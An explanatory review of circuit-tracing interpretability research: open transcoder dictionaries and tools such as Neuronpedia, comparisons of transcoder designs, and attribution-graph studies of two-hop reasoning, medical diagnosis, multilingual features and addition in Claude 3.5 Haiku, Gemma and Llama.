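Neuronpedia is a website for exploring the features of language models. Its circuit-tracing page, which Decode Research built around circuit-tracer, requires no programming. A visitor types a prompt, waits a few seconds for the graph, groups the features into supernodes and shares the result as a link. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other software. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June 2025.

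In August the site added interventions for Gemma 2 2B and graphs for Qwen3 4B. Lin said at the time that prompts could be at most 64 tokens long. That is long enough for the Dallas prompt but too short for most conversations with an assistant or for a model's written reasoning on a hard problem.

Visitors rely heavily on the site's feature labels, which a language model writes. The older labelling method mostly used the tokens on which a feature was most active. It labelled one late feature in Gemma 2 2B "citation numbers". A newer method also uses the tokens that come next, which in this case were all the number 8, and it labelled the feature "say 8". In a graph, the first label suggests that the model has recognised a topic, while the second suggests that it is about to produce a particular token. Lin acknowledges that the newer method may miss subtle patterns across longer texts.

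On the small model Qwen3 1.7B, outsiders can now partly examine the attention patterns that the published Haiku graphs treat as fixed. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can draw this model's graphs with sparse features that the research group OpenMOSS also trained for the attention layers. For each attention feature, the site lists the pairs of other features that contributed most to moving information from one token position to another.

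### Which models have open dictionaries?

Drawing a graph takes little compute once a dictionary exists, but training the dictionary takes much more. Outsiders therefore mostly study models for which somebody has already published a dictionary.

The first sets covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Google DeepMind had trained the Gemma PLTs for an earlier project, Gemma Scope, and the circuit-tracer team trained the Llama ones. The team later added CLTs for both models, the largest with 2.5 million features. Hanna's collection *Qwen-3 Transcoders* contains sets for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The list on the *Circuit-Tracer* package page now also includes a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and PLTs for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

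The Gemma 3 dictionaries are part of Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released on 19 December 2025. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe transcoders for every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes. They trained CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, because a CLT's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers.

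Smaller groups and individuals have also published transcoders. BluelightAI's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* covers the base versions of the two smallest Qwen3 models. BluelightAI trained these transcoders on roughly 750 million tokens, with 20,480 features per layer. A developer who goes by KokosDev published transcoders for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. *Sparse Transcoders for Qwen2.5-VL-7B* reports a sparsity of about 10%, which would mean around 800 active features per layer on each token. Haiku's dictionary averages 235 active features per token in all its layers combined, so graphs from KokosDev's transcoders would be far more crowded.

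| Model | Parameters | Type | Trainer | Model version, and training text where documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | PLT | Google DeepMind | Base |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | CLT (two sizes) | circuit-tracer team | Base |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | PLT and CLT | circuit-tracer team | Base |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | PLT | circuit-tracer team | Chat; general text for the 4B set |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B | CLT | BluelightAI | Base |
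| GPT-OSS | 20B | CLT | circuit-tracer team | Chat |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | PLT | Google DeepMind | Base on pretraining text; chat on conversations |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B | CLT | Google DeepMind | Base on pretraining text; chat on conversations |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B | PLT | KokosDev | Chat |

Two more sets are OpenMOSS's transcoders and attention features for Qwen3 1.7B, and a group of PLTs from Zhao and colleagues at Meta. The Meta transcoders use a Top-K rule, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features on each token and sets the rest to zero. Lin and colleagues report that circuit-tracer can now load them.

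The last column of the table matters most for behaviour learned in finetuning, such as refusals. Neuronpedia's *10-TRANSCODER-HP*, the page for layer 10 of Qwen3 4B, lists 163,840 features and gives the training text as the Pile, a large collection of general writing. But Qwen3 4B is a chat model that can reason in writing before it answers. A transcoder learns features that are useful on its training text, and general text rarely includes assistants declining requests. So if a graph of Qwen3 4B contains no refusal feature, the model may still have one that the transcoders didn't learn.

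Gemma Scope 2 is the best open resource for checking this. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the base models' dictionaries and trained them further on conversations, with prompts from two public datasets and responses written by Gemma. They cite earlier work from Google DeepMind in which most features carried over from a base model to its chat version without much change. That result is more reassuring about features for ordinary concepts such as Texas than about features involved in refusals.

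Researchers have also applied the method beyond text. Besides the work on Gemma-3-4b-it described earlier, *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts transcoders and circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], an open image-generation model. The model generates an image over a series of timesteps, so the transcoders also take the current timestep as an input.

### Which kind of transcoder works best?

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with PLTs on 18L, which outside researchers could not use to repeat the comparison. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a similar comparison on GPT-2 small. They trained both designs on 100 million tokens, with roughly equal numbers of parameters. Each CLT feature needs many more decoder vectors than a PLT feature, so the PLTs had four times as many features.

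They tested the dictionaries on 260 curated prompts and measured a replacement score for the graphs. To calculate it, they trace the influence on the output back to where it entered the graph, which is either a prompt token or an error node. The score is the share that comes from tokens. A score of 0.8 means that a fifth of the influence comes from error nodes, which represent activity that the features failed to reconstruct.

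Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) at the same sparsity, though the PLTs were not dramatically worse. The choice of activation function made less difference. JumpReLU did best in CLTs but needs careful tuning, and the researchers call Top-K a solid alternative.

The researchers had hoped that adding a skip connection to a PLT would give much of the benefit of a CLT with less compute. A skip connection is an extra linear path, with no sparsity penalty, from an MLP layer's input to the transcoder's estimate of the layer's output. On GPT-2, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error of PLTs but did not improve the replacement score. The researchers believe the skip path also passes on errors from earlier layers, which then affect everything downstream. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections gave PLTs some advantage, but CLTs still did better.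 Google DeepMind's later Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders with and without skip connections, so others can repeat this test on larger models.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a skip PLT further so that the whole replacement model's predictions would match GPT-2's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore imitate the original's answers better while its features account for a little less of how the answer arises in the graph.

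Researchers can get a small graph by training a transcoder with very few active features, or by training a less sparse one and pruning its graphs. On GPT-2, combining the two worked best. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that the transcoder should have about five to ten times as many active features per token as the final graph, so someone who wants 20 per token after pruning would train a transcoder with 100 to 200 active features per token.

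These results are a good reason to prefer a CLT when one is available, but they come mostly from one small, old model. The replacement score also doesn't measure mechanistic faithfulness, since influence through a shortcut that only the CLT uses still counts as explained.

### Training a new dictionary

A researcher whose model is not in the table has to train a dictionary first. Storing the MLP inputs and outputs for the training takes more than 130 terabytes for one billion tokens of Llama 3.2 1B, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues.

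EleutherAI's clt-training library avoids storing these activations by computing them when needed and then discarding them. This makes it suitable for groups with few GPUs, but it cannot shuffle the training data, a standard step. According to the joint study, skipping this step hardly affects the finished dictionary but makes training less stable.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) instead compresses the stored activations, from about 20 to about 4 terabytes for a run on 300 million tokens. Part of the saving comes from storing each number in 8 bits, which introduces an error of 12.5% when the numbers are read back. The library also splits the CLT's features across several GPUs. By the paper's formula, a CLT with 98,304 features in each of Llama's 16 layers would have about 27 billion parameters, over twenty times as many as Llama itself.

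Draye and colleagues trained a somewhat smaller CLT, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 across this model and GPT-2. CLT-Forge labels the features automatically and displays the graphs in its own interface, but it leaves the attribution to circuit-tracer, so it is not another independent check on that calculation. Draye and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source implementation for training CLTs on a model of this size. The circuit-tracer team had already published finished CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B in August 2025, on the same day that Lin announced EleutherAI's training library. CLT-Forge adds a single program for the whole process.

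### Automatic grouping

To read a graph, a person can spend an hour or two sorting its features into supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this job to GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The model first describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, then groups the descriptions. This cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585.

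They compared the automatic groups with those in 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read the description of a supernode and had to pick its one member out of ten features. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size, against 10% by chance. In a second test, which used example texts, the two kinds of group did equally well.

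These scores show that the automatic groups have recognisable themes, but the features in a group may not do the same job in the circuit, because the program doesn't use the graph's edges or each feature's layer and token position. On arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse to capture the known structure. The program seems more useful for searching. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, had a language model select ten and found two of those interesting. A search on this scale could eventually show how common a mechanism is in an open model.

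### What remains closed

Anthropic has published neither Haiku's weights nor the 30-million-feature CLT behind its graphs. Outsiders therefore cannot generate graphs for new Haiku prompts, so they cannot check whether a published mechanism still appears when the prompt is reworded. They also cannot repeat an intervention or train another dictionary to see whether it leads to the same explanation.

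Researchers outside Anthropic can examine the graphs from the papers, which Lin lists among Neuronpedia's featured graphs. They can follow the edges and read the texts that activate a feature to decide whether its label fits. They can also regroup the features or analyse a graph's structure with other software. For example, Michael Kenney's circuit-motifs tool, which Lin and colleagues describe, searches any graph in Neuronpedia's format for recurring patterns of connections. But the published graphs are successful cases, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often the method fails on Haiku.

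Customers could once also check the work by querying Haiku. The text they received didn't reveal any mechanism, but they could use it to test whether the behaviour that a graph explains is real and general. For instance, they could ask about hundreds of invented people to see whether Haiku declined to answer as reliably as it did for "Michael Batkin". If it often answered, the published mechanism would still explain the original prompt but would matter less.

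Outside researchers have largely lost the option of querying Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists its retirement date as 19 February 2026, two months after the company notified developers. Requests to the model now fail on all of Anthropic's own platforms. The recommended replacement, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a different model, so its answers cannot confirm what Claude 3.5 Haiku would have said.

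Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude models through their own services, which have their own retirement dates. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, confirms in *Model lifecycle* that the dates on its Bedrock service can differ from Anthropic's. Bedrock gives older models "Legacy" status before withdrawing them. AWS says that new customers cannot use a Legacy model and that existing customers can lose access if they leave it unused for a long time. One customer who lost access this way asked on Amazon's help forum how to reactivate the model, in *Claude 3.5 Haiku marked as Legacy in us-west-2*. Bedrock may therefore have extended access for some regular users, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to start checking Haiku's behaviour now.

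Anthropic lists the loss of access for ongoing and comparative research as one downside of retiring models. It has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to make past models available again someday. If it offers Haiku on the same terms as before, outside researchers could resume the behavioural tests, but they would still need the weights to repeat the interventions.

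## Do the models reason in several steps before answering?

On the Dallas prompt, Haiku goes through an intermediate step. Features for Texas become active, although the prompt never names the state, and they help produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Researchers have since found both the intermediate step and the direct link in Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model.

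Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it means combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Haiku has to combine them in a single forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps, because "Austin" is the next token.

### Three paths to "Austin"

Lindsey and colleagues sorted the important features on this prompt into six supernodes. Three of them, "capital", "state" and "Dallas", correspond to words in the prompt. The "capital" supernode includes four features most active on that exact word and some that respond to the idea in other languages, such as Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The "Texas" supernode contains features for various Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin.

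The other two supernodes contain output features. "Say a capital" promotes the names of capitals, and "say Austin" promotes "Austin" specifically. One feature in "say Austin" is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers included it because "Austin" is the token it promotes most.

The simplified graph has three paths:

- "Dallas", with some help from "state", activates "Texas", which promotes "Austin".
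- "Capital" activates "say a capital", which also promotes "Austin".
- "Dallas" activates "say Austin" directly.

The first two paths work together. "Texas" alone could lead to Houston or another word associated with the state, and "say a capital" alone could lead to Paris. Each path raises the score of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features.

The third path is a shortcut. A model trained on text that often mentions Dallas and Austin together could answer correctly without identifying the state. Influences on a feature add up, so the shortcut and the path through Texas can both contribute to the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning in Haiku. The graph doesn't reliably show how much each contributes, partly because a CLT can represent several steps as one.

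### Suppressing Dallas and replacing Texas

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time in Haiku itself, setting its features to −2 times their original activation. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" features fell to zero, but "say a capital" stayed largely the same. Haiku then gave other state capitals, including Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged, and the most likely next word became "Texas". Suppressing "state" made little difference, lowering the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 91%.

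The drop in the "Texas" features is weak evidence on its own, because the method almost guarantees an effect along a direct edge. The change in Haiku's answers is more informative, but it can't show whether Haiku relied on the path through Texas or the shortcut, because suppressing "Dallas" blocks both.

Replacing the Texas features with those of another state is a better test. The researchers traced a second prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", and got a matching graph with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and inserted the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%, even though the prompt still contained "Dallas" and the "Dallas" features remained active. If Haiku had only memorised the sentence, inserting the California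 features should not have produced California's capital.

They repeated the experiment with features from four other prompts, suppressing Texas at −2× each time:

| Features inserted | City in the source prompt | Strength | Haiku's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
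| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The three swaps that needed the stronger injection all involved something other than a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may "fit" less naturally into the circuit active on the Dallas prompt. This makes sense, since the prompt asks for a state's capital and some of the "say a capital" features favour US state capitals. The results still show that the second step is fairly general, because the same circuit can produce the capital of a province, a country or an ancient empire. But an 8× injection is far from the model's normal operation, so these three swaps are weaker evidence about what Haiku ordinarily does.

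The swaps also don't show how much the shortcut matters. The researchers pushed the Texas features well below zero, which works against "Austin" and could have overwhelmed the direct link from Dallas. To test whether the shortcut is enough by itself, they would have needed to set the Texas features to zero, insert nothing, and see how often Haiku still answered "Austin".

### Medical diagnoses

The medical cases are less straightforward because the intermediate step is a choice between several possible diagnoses. In the main example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Haiku has to name one other symptom to ask about, and its most likely answers are visual disturbances and proteinuria (excess protein in the urine).

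Both symptoms that Haiku suggested are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt does not contain the word "preeclampsia", but Lindsey and colleagues found active features that normally respond most strongly to it. These features received by far their strongest input from the pregnancy features, followed by the blood-pressure features, and only weak input from the other findings. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms of the condition, including these two. Features for a rival explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active.

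When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for other symptoms of preeclampsia mostly switched off, while those for the alternative diagnosis barely changed. Haiku then suggested asking about decreased appetite, and explained that this could help confirm or rule out an inflamed gallbladder. Decreased appetite is a common symptom of the alternative diagnosis in the graph, which makes the result more convincing than if Haiku had only stopped giving its old answer.

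Shorter cases show how much the reasoning varies. In one, Haiku suggests asking a feverish patient with a stiff neck about a rash, and the graph has a simple path from neck stiffness to meningitis to "rash". In another, a woman has a sudden severe headache after exercise, and Haiku suggests asking about neck stiffness. Features for bleeding around the brain support that answer, as expected, but features for meningitis symptoms are also active, even though meningitis is not particularly likely.

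The last patient is a 45-year-old man with fatigue, worsening shortness of breath and swollen ankles, which suggest heart failure. Haiku proposes asking about chest pain. This is a good question because chest pain is more typical of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, than of heart failure. In the graph, the heart-failure features receive input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness, but the features for acute coronary syndrome receive only weak input from the listed symptoms.

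Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from this graph whether Haiku had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, or whether it mattered that acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening. The graph also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a patient with heart symptoms makes the model likely to mention chest pain. Haiku wrote a sensible clinical rationale, but only after it had given the answer.

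The researchers say that Haiku seems to use many heuristics in parallel on such prompts, some more clinically sound than others. They stress that the prompts describe textbook cases with a clear leading diagnosis. The preeclampsia experiment is good evidence that an unstated diagnosis can influence Haiku's answer, but much weaker evidence that Haiku weighs diagnoses against each other as a doctor would.

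### The Dallas circuit in Gemma 2 2B

Gemma 2 2B has the same structure of city, state and capital. In their review of work on open models, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features activate first, followed by "say Austin" features, while other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin. Neuronpedia's *Circuit-Tracer* page also has a public graph for the wording used with Haiku, drawn with PLTs.

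Multi-step reasoning was one of the first behaviours Anthropic studied with the open tools, in both Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B. The main tutorial listed on the *Circuit-Tracer* package page replicates findings from the *Biology* paper, and another notebook combines annotated Gemma graphs with interventions.

In these interventions, the user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and the activation it should have. The library returns the model's new scores for the next token and the other features' new activations. To repeat the California experiment, for example, a user would find the California features on an Oakland prompt, insert them into the Dallas prompt, turn down the Texas features, and check whether "Sacramento" now scores higher than "Austin".

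Patel and colleagues tested Gemma on 100 two-hop prompts, half about US states and half about other countries. The prompts asked, for example, for the capital of the state containing Birmingham or the country containing Munich. Their automatic method found a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. They checked the other three by hand and found that two contained suitable features the method had failed to group, while one had none. They had pruned the graphs heavily, to about 40 to 80 nodes, so the intermediate features were among the most influential.

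The language model that labelled the features had access to the prompt, which probably indicated which state or country to expect and may have biased the labels slightly towards it. But Patel and colleagues also tested the feature groups in Gemma. Setting the features to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it. Zeroing is a milder intervention than the −2× suppressions on Haiku, and it shows what happens when the intermediate step is missing.

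Doubling the features helped even on prompts that Gemma had initially got wrong, where it had represented the right state or country but failed to name its capital. So a small model can complete the first step but fail at the second, or its second step can be too weak to outweigh other influences on the answer.

### Swapping states on a larger scale

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran the swap experiment on all 2,450 pairs of US states, again in Gemma 2 2B but with a CLT. For each pair, they suppressed features from one state's graph and amplified features from the other's. In one example, the prompt mentioned Fort Wayne, Indiana, and the intervention changed Gemma's answer from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St Paul", the capital of Minnesota.

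The swaps succeeded for 72.8% of the pairs. Swapping the same number of random features in each layer succeeded for 0.7%, and swapping the features with the highest influence, regardless of what they represented, succeeded for 4.2%. The labels therefore contain real information that the influence ranking alone does not.

These figures are a less direct measure of the intermediate step than the swaps on Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues replaced only the state features, whereas Birardi and Paulo could change the features for the city, the state and the capital. They tried every combination of the three, searched for a better intervention strength if the first attempt failed, and counted the best result. Some of their successes may have come just from amplifying features that promote the target capital. Changing the state and capital features together generally worked better than changing all three.

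The human-annotated Dallas graph from Neuronpedia has 21 features, which were enough to change the answer to "Austin" for 38 of the 49 other states, compared with 40 for the automatic groups. But the annotated features carried only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output, so the diagram omits most of the graph. The automatic groups carried only 53%, even with 458 features.

Results were much less consistent for other kinds of fact. Swaps succeeded for 77.8% of pairs when the prompt named a fictional character and asked for the author, but for 41.7% when it named a product and asked for the founder of the company that makes it. Only 18.9% succeeded when the prompt asked for the first name of a painting's artist. Birardi and Paulo could not tell whether the failures came from their grouping method, the graphs or the transcoder. Gemma may lack a clear intermediate step for these questions,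 but the experiment doesn't establish this.

Their random controls also affect how to read the suppression experiments on Haiku. In three of the four domains, random features reduced the original answer even more than the labelled features did, but they didn't steer the model towards the intended new answer. Making a model stop saying "Austin" is therefore easy, and Lindsey and colleagues report no random control for the Dallas prompt. But they also made Haiku answer Sacramento, Atlanta and Beijing as intended, which is much harder to explain without a real intermediate step.

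### The same groups in Llama's neurons

All the experiments so far depend on transcoders, which might show a neat intermediate step that the model itself doesn't use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by tracing the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly. Its method makes the model linear on each prompt, much as circuit tracing does, but it requires no separately trained dictionary and has no reconstruction error.

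On the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the output. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey's team had described in Haiku. Changing the activity of any group except "state" could change Llama's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states. The exception fits the result on Haiku, where suppressing "state" also had little effect.

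Arora and colleagues could switch Llama's top answer from the capital to the state for most of their 50 questions by changing a single "say a capital" neuron. With that neuron turned down, Llama would answer "Texas" instead of "Austin", as expected if it had identified the state but failed to take the second step. *ADAG* (2026), the team's follow-up on automatic grouping, describes the circuits in Haiku and Llama as very similar.

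The match is not fully independent, because the researchers knew which six groups they were looking for and chose fewer than a tenth of the influential neurons. Some of the neurons are also less specific than their group names. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Still, the steering results make it unlikely that the intermediate step is only a product of Anthropic's transcoder.

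### How much does a 2-billion-parameter model already show?

For two-hop questions about places, Gemma 2 2B shows most of what researchers found in Haiku. It has features for the state that the question doesn't name and a shortcut that bypasses them, and its answer changes when researchers change those features. The evidence from Gemma is better in one respect, because it covers a hundred prompts and thousands of swaps, while the Haiku study reports one main prompt and five replacements.

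The models differ most clearly in how reliably the circuit produces the answer. On nearly the same Dallas prompt, Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 30%, compared with Haiku's 98%. Birardi and Paulo found that they could hardly ever steer Gemma towards the capitals of some states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, probably because Gemma rarely gives those cities a high score. A larger model may therefore use much the same two steps but recall the state's capital more reliably.

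The results on Gemma are much weaker evidence about the medical cases. The two-hop prompts used on Gemma each have one correct intermediate answer, such as Texas or Germany, which the model only has to retrieve. The preeclampsia prompt requires the model to combine several findings and favour one diagnosis while features for another remain active. Researchers could run diagnostic prompts like this one on the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, for which open transcoders exist.

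## Are the same mechanisms reused across languages and kinds of arithmetic?

Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses mechanisms across languages and kinds of arithmetic. It uses many of the same middle-layer features to name the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. A feature that helps it add 36 and 59 also helps it predict the year in a journal citation. Researchers have found shared multilingual features and a reused addition mechanism in open models too. But other studies of how models represent numbers suggest that attribution graphs miss part of how models add.

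### The same request in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the same unfinished sentence in three languages. The English version is `The opposite of "small" is "` and the French one is `Le contraire de "petit" est "`. Each prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer. Haiku answers with the word for "big" in the prompt's language.

The three graphs have nearly the same structure. Features for small size become active at the word "small", "petit" or "小", and antonym features at the final token. Together they activate "say large" features, which are active in many languages. A separate set of features tracks the language of the text. In French text, for example, some respond to an opening quotation mark and others to the beginning of the document. These features activate the output features for the French word.

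The supernodes that the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 are active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active on the French prompt but have too little influence on the French answer to remain after pruning. So Haiku shares features across languages on this task, but the most influential ones vary with the language. Neither number is an estimate of sharing across the whole model, because the researchers had already grouped these features as multilingual.

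The graphs also leave out a central link, the one from the antonym features to "say large". The antonym features seem to act by changing where the attention heads attend, which the method treats as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues draw this link as a dotted line and suggest that the example could count as a counterexample to their method. The argument for a shared circuit therefore depends heavily on the interventions.

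### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

Lindsey and colleagues divide the task into an operation (finding the antonym), an operand ("small") and a language. They tried to change each part without changing the other two.

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers traced the English prompt `A synonym of "small" is "` and found a group of synonym features at the same depth as the antonym features. They then suppressed the antonym features on all three original prompts and inserted the synonym features. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, even though the inserted features came from an English prompt. The "say large" features weakened, while features earlier in the circuit stayed the same.

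For this swap, the researchers set the synonym features to 6 times their activation on the synonym prompt, though about 4 times was enough to change the answer in every language. Both levels are unnaturally high, so the experiment provides little evidence about how strongly these features act in normal use. But the similar crossover point is what we would expect if the features feed into the same circuit in all three languages. The encoder vectors of the synonym and antonym features also all have positive dot products with one another, so Haiku doesn't simply represent the two operations as opposite directions.

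To change the operand, the researchers replaced the size features at the word "small" with heat features from an English prompt about "hot". Many features respond to either word, so the researchers chose the ones with the most influence in the graph. Haiku then gave the opposite of "hot" in each language, even though the prompt still contained the word for "small".

The language features are in the first few layers, at the final token. When the researchers replaced one language's features with another's, Haiku gave the same answer in the new language.

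The operation and operand swaps are the best evidence for sharing because features taken from English text also worked in the French and Chinese computations. If Haiku had a separate antonym circuit for each language, an English synonym feature should have had little effect on a Chinese answer.

### How much do the languages share?

To look beyond single prompts, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they listed the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, if 300 features were active in the English paragraph, 250 in the French one and 110 in both, the combined list would have 440 features and the overlap would be 110/440,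 or 0.25. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

The overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. This makes sense, because the first layers have to process the words of a particular language and the last layers have to produce them. The overlap was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller research model. The difference was largest for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

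A larger dictionary probably doesn't explain this difference. Ameisen and colleagues found that features become more specific as dictionaries grow, which should, if anything, reduce the overlap in Haiku. But the two models may also have been trained on different amounts of French and Chinese text, and a comparison of two models can't separate the effect of model size from that of training data.

Researchers disagree about whether multilingual models work in English internally. Some have found features that many languages share, while Schut and colleagues argue that models favour English representations. Wendler and colleagues argue that the representations are multilingual but closest to English.

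The Haiku results also suggest that mechanisms are partly reused across languages. The features in the middle layers are multilingual, but English has an advantage when the model produces a word. The "say large" features often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

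English quotation marks have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English "say large" features. They act mostly by suppressing features that make the English word less likely. For example, one English-quote feature has its strongest negative edge to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages and suppresses it in others, especially English. In this sense English is the default, and Haiku needs additional features to answer in another language.

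### Multilingual features in open models

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a graph of Gemma 2 2B for the same French prompt about "petit". The graph shows which features lead to the French answer. To find out whether Gemma uses the same circuit in English, researchers would have to compare it with a graph for the English prompt or swap features between the two.

The most thorough open study varies the mix of languages in the training data, which outsiders can't observe in Haiku. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on combinations of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Four are 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters, trained on web text, and four are 4-layer models with about 69 million, trained on simple stories. In each group, the share of English ranges from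 90% down to 20%, with the rest split evenly among the other languages. The ninth model has 12 layers and was trained without English. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on a balanced mix of languages and also examined Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

They gave each feature a multilingual score based on how evenly its activity is spread over the five languages:

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

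Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of text sequences activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$. The score is 0 if the feature is active in only one language and, after rescaling, 1 if it is active equally often in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score is low in the early layers, rises sharply in the middle and falls again towards the output. Harrasse and colleagues call this curve U-shaped, though it is closer to an upside-down U. They found it with every training mix, and Llama 3.2 1B has a similar pattern. The model without English also has it, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so a shared space in the middle layers doesn't depend on English. The 4-layer models have roughly equal scores in all layers, which suggests that a model needs a minimum depth to develop separate stages.

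Still, as English's share of the training data grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84%. English also has fewer of the very frequent late-layer features that mark a language, some of which are active on more than half of all tokens in their language. Harrasse and colleagues interpret this shortage as a sign that English is the default output language, much as Lindsey's team did for Haiku.

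Their interventions were less straightforward than those on Haiku. They switched off the late features for one language and added those for another, using activations from translated prompts. This made the word in the new language much more likely, but getting the model to choose it usually required changing other features or trying several strengths. As in Haiku, they also found early features that indicate the output language after a quotation mark, but these weren't consistently present on other kinds of prompt. The antonym prompts may therefore make the language look easier to separate than it usually is.

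Models do worse outside English even though they share much across languages. A model can have a good shared circuit for a task and still fail in one language because it processes that language's input or output badly. When Harrasse and colleagues finetuned models on Arabic, Chinese or German, the largest changes were in the late layers, where finetuning strengthened the features that turn a shared meaning into words of the target language. Arabic also had a problem in the first few layers, which have to reassemble words that the tokenizer often splits into small fragments.

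These models are far smaller than commercial ones, but they show that shared middle layers are common in models trained on many languages, not just Haiku. Haiku is the only model in which researchers have swapped all three of the operation, the operand and the language, each separately.

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows a more exact analysis because researchers can test a feature on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts of the form `calc: a+b=`, with both numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature, they plotted its activity at the equals sign on a grid, with one number on each axis. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular sum, and a regular grid of points means it responds to particular last digits. The researchers used the plots to correct several labels. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" based on ordinary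 text, but the plot showed that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9.

On the prompt `calc: 36+59=`, Haiku's graph has parallel paths:

- The last-digit path starts with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They activate a feature for the combination, written "_6 + _9", which activates "the sum ends in 5".
- The rough-magnitude path starts with features for the approximate size of each number. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates "the sum is near 92".

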